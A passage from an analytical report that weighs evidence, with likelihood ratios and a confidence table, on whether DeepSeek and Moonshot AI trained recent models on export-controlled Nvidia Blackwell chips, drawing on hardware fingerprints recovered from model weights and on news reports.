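The surviving rows are some evidence against the official's prediction, because DeepSeek would have been less likely to leave them if it had tried to remove every sign of American chips. But nobody had published this method of reading chips from weights when V4 came out in April, so DeepSeek may not have known that the rows gave anything away. Suppose the rows had a 50% chance of surviving if DeepSeek tried to remove such signs, and a 95% chance if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5 ÷ 0.95, or 0.53, which lowers the probability that DeepSeek tried from an initial 70% to about 55%.

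"Technical indicators" could also mean other things. DeepSeek left the chip model out of its V4 report, which fits the prediction, and DePue recovered no signature from the later V4.1-Flash.

The analysis strongly supports the official's claim about Blackwells but casts doubt on the separate prediction that the traces would be removed. That prediction had made the Blackwell claim harder to disprove, because a believer could have explained a file without traces as a successful clean-up. Only a match could settle much, and DePue found one. Nobody outside the government has been able to check the location.

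### Moonshot's chips in Thailand

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has the same fingerprint as V4-Pro, but officials and reporters have described quite different routes to the chips. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. The first of these two allegations gives no location, but Quartz (2026) merged them in a summary saying that Moonshot acquired the servers in Thailand.

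The Information reported another route a week later. According to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*, Moonshot combined capacity from at least two Chinese cloud providers because none of them had enough Blackwells alone. Those providers' chips might be in China or abroad. K3's weights would look the same whichever of these routes Moonshot used.

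The fingerprint can sometimes rule out particular machines, however. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) recounts a November Bloomberg report on documents that show Moonshot renting 32 of these servers, which Moonshot disputes. A B300 has 148 processing units and K3 matches a chip with 152, so K3's starting values didn't come from those servers. The servers might have produced the small part of Kimi K2.7-Code that matches a B200 or B300, or Moonshot might just use them to answer users' questions.

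According to Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*, the Bureau of Industry and Security was formally investigating Chinese companies' access to American chips by July. The bureau is much better placed than outsiders to obtain a Thai landlord's leases.

### The five links for DeepSeek

The percentages below are judgments, and each one assumes that the links above it hold.

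| Link | Best evidence | Confidence | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwells existed and DeepSeek had access to them | The B300 that reproduced 445 rows of V4-Flash | 97% | A full repeat of the test by a named outside group |
| They were in China | The Information's six sources and the US official | 70% | Serial numbers in a Chinese loan filing, or a lease for a data centre abroad |
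| DeepSeek ran them | The official's reference to DeepSeek's own data centre, and its habit of running its own sites | 85% | The electricity contract and equipment list for the Inner Mongolia site |
| It trained a V4 model on them | The starting values in the weights | 90% | Training logs that identify the machines |
| They arrived unlawfully | No known US licence for Blackwells to DeepSeek | 98% | US licence records and the seller's shipping papers |

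Multiplying these gives about 51% for the full claim that DeepSeek used smuggled chips in its own data centre. The narrower claim that it used Blackwells is almost certain. Serial numbers placing the chips in China would raise the full claim to about 73%. A lease showing that DeepSeek trained both V4 models in Malaysia would reduce it to almost nothing, though the fingerprint would be unchanged.
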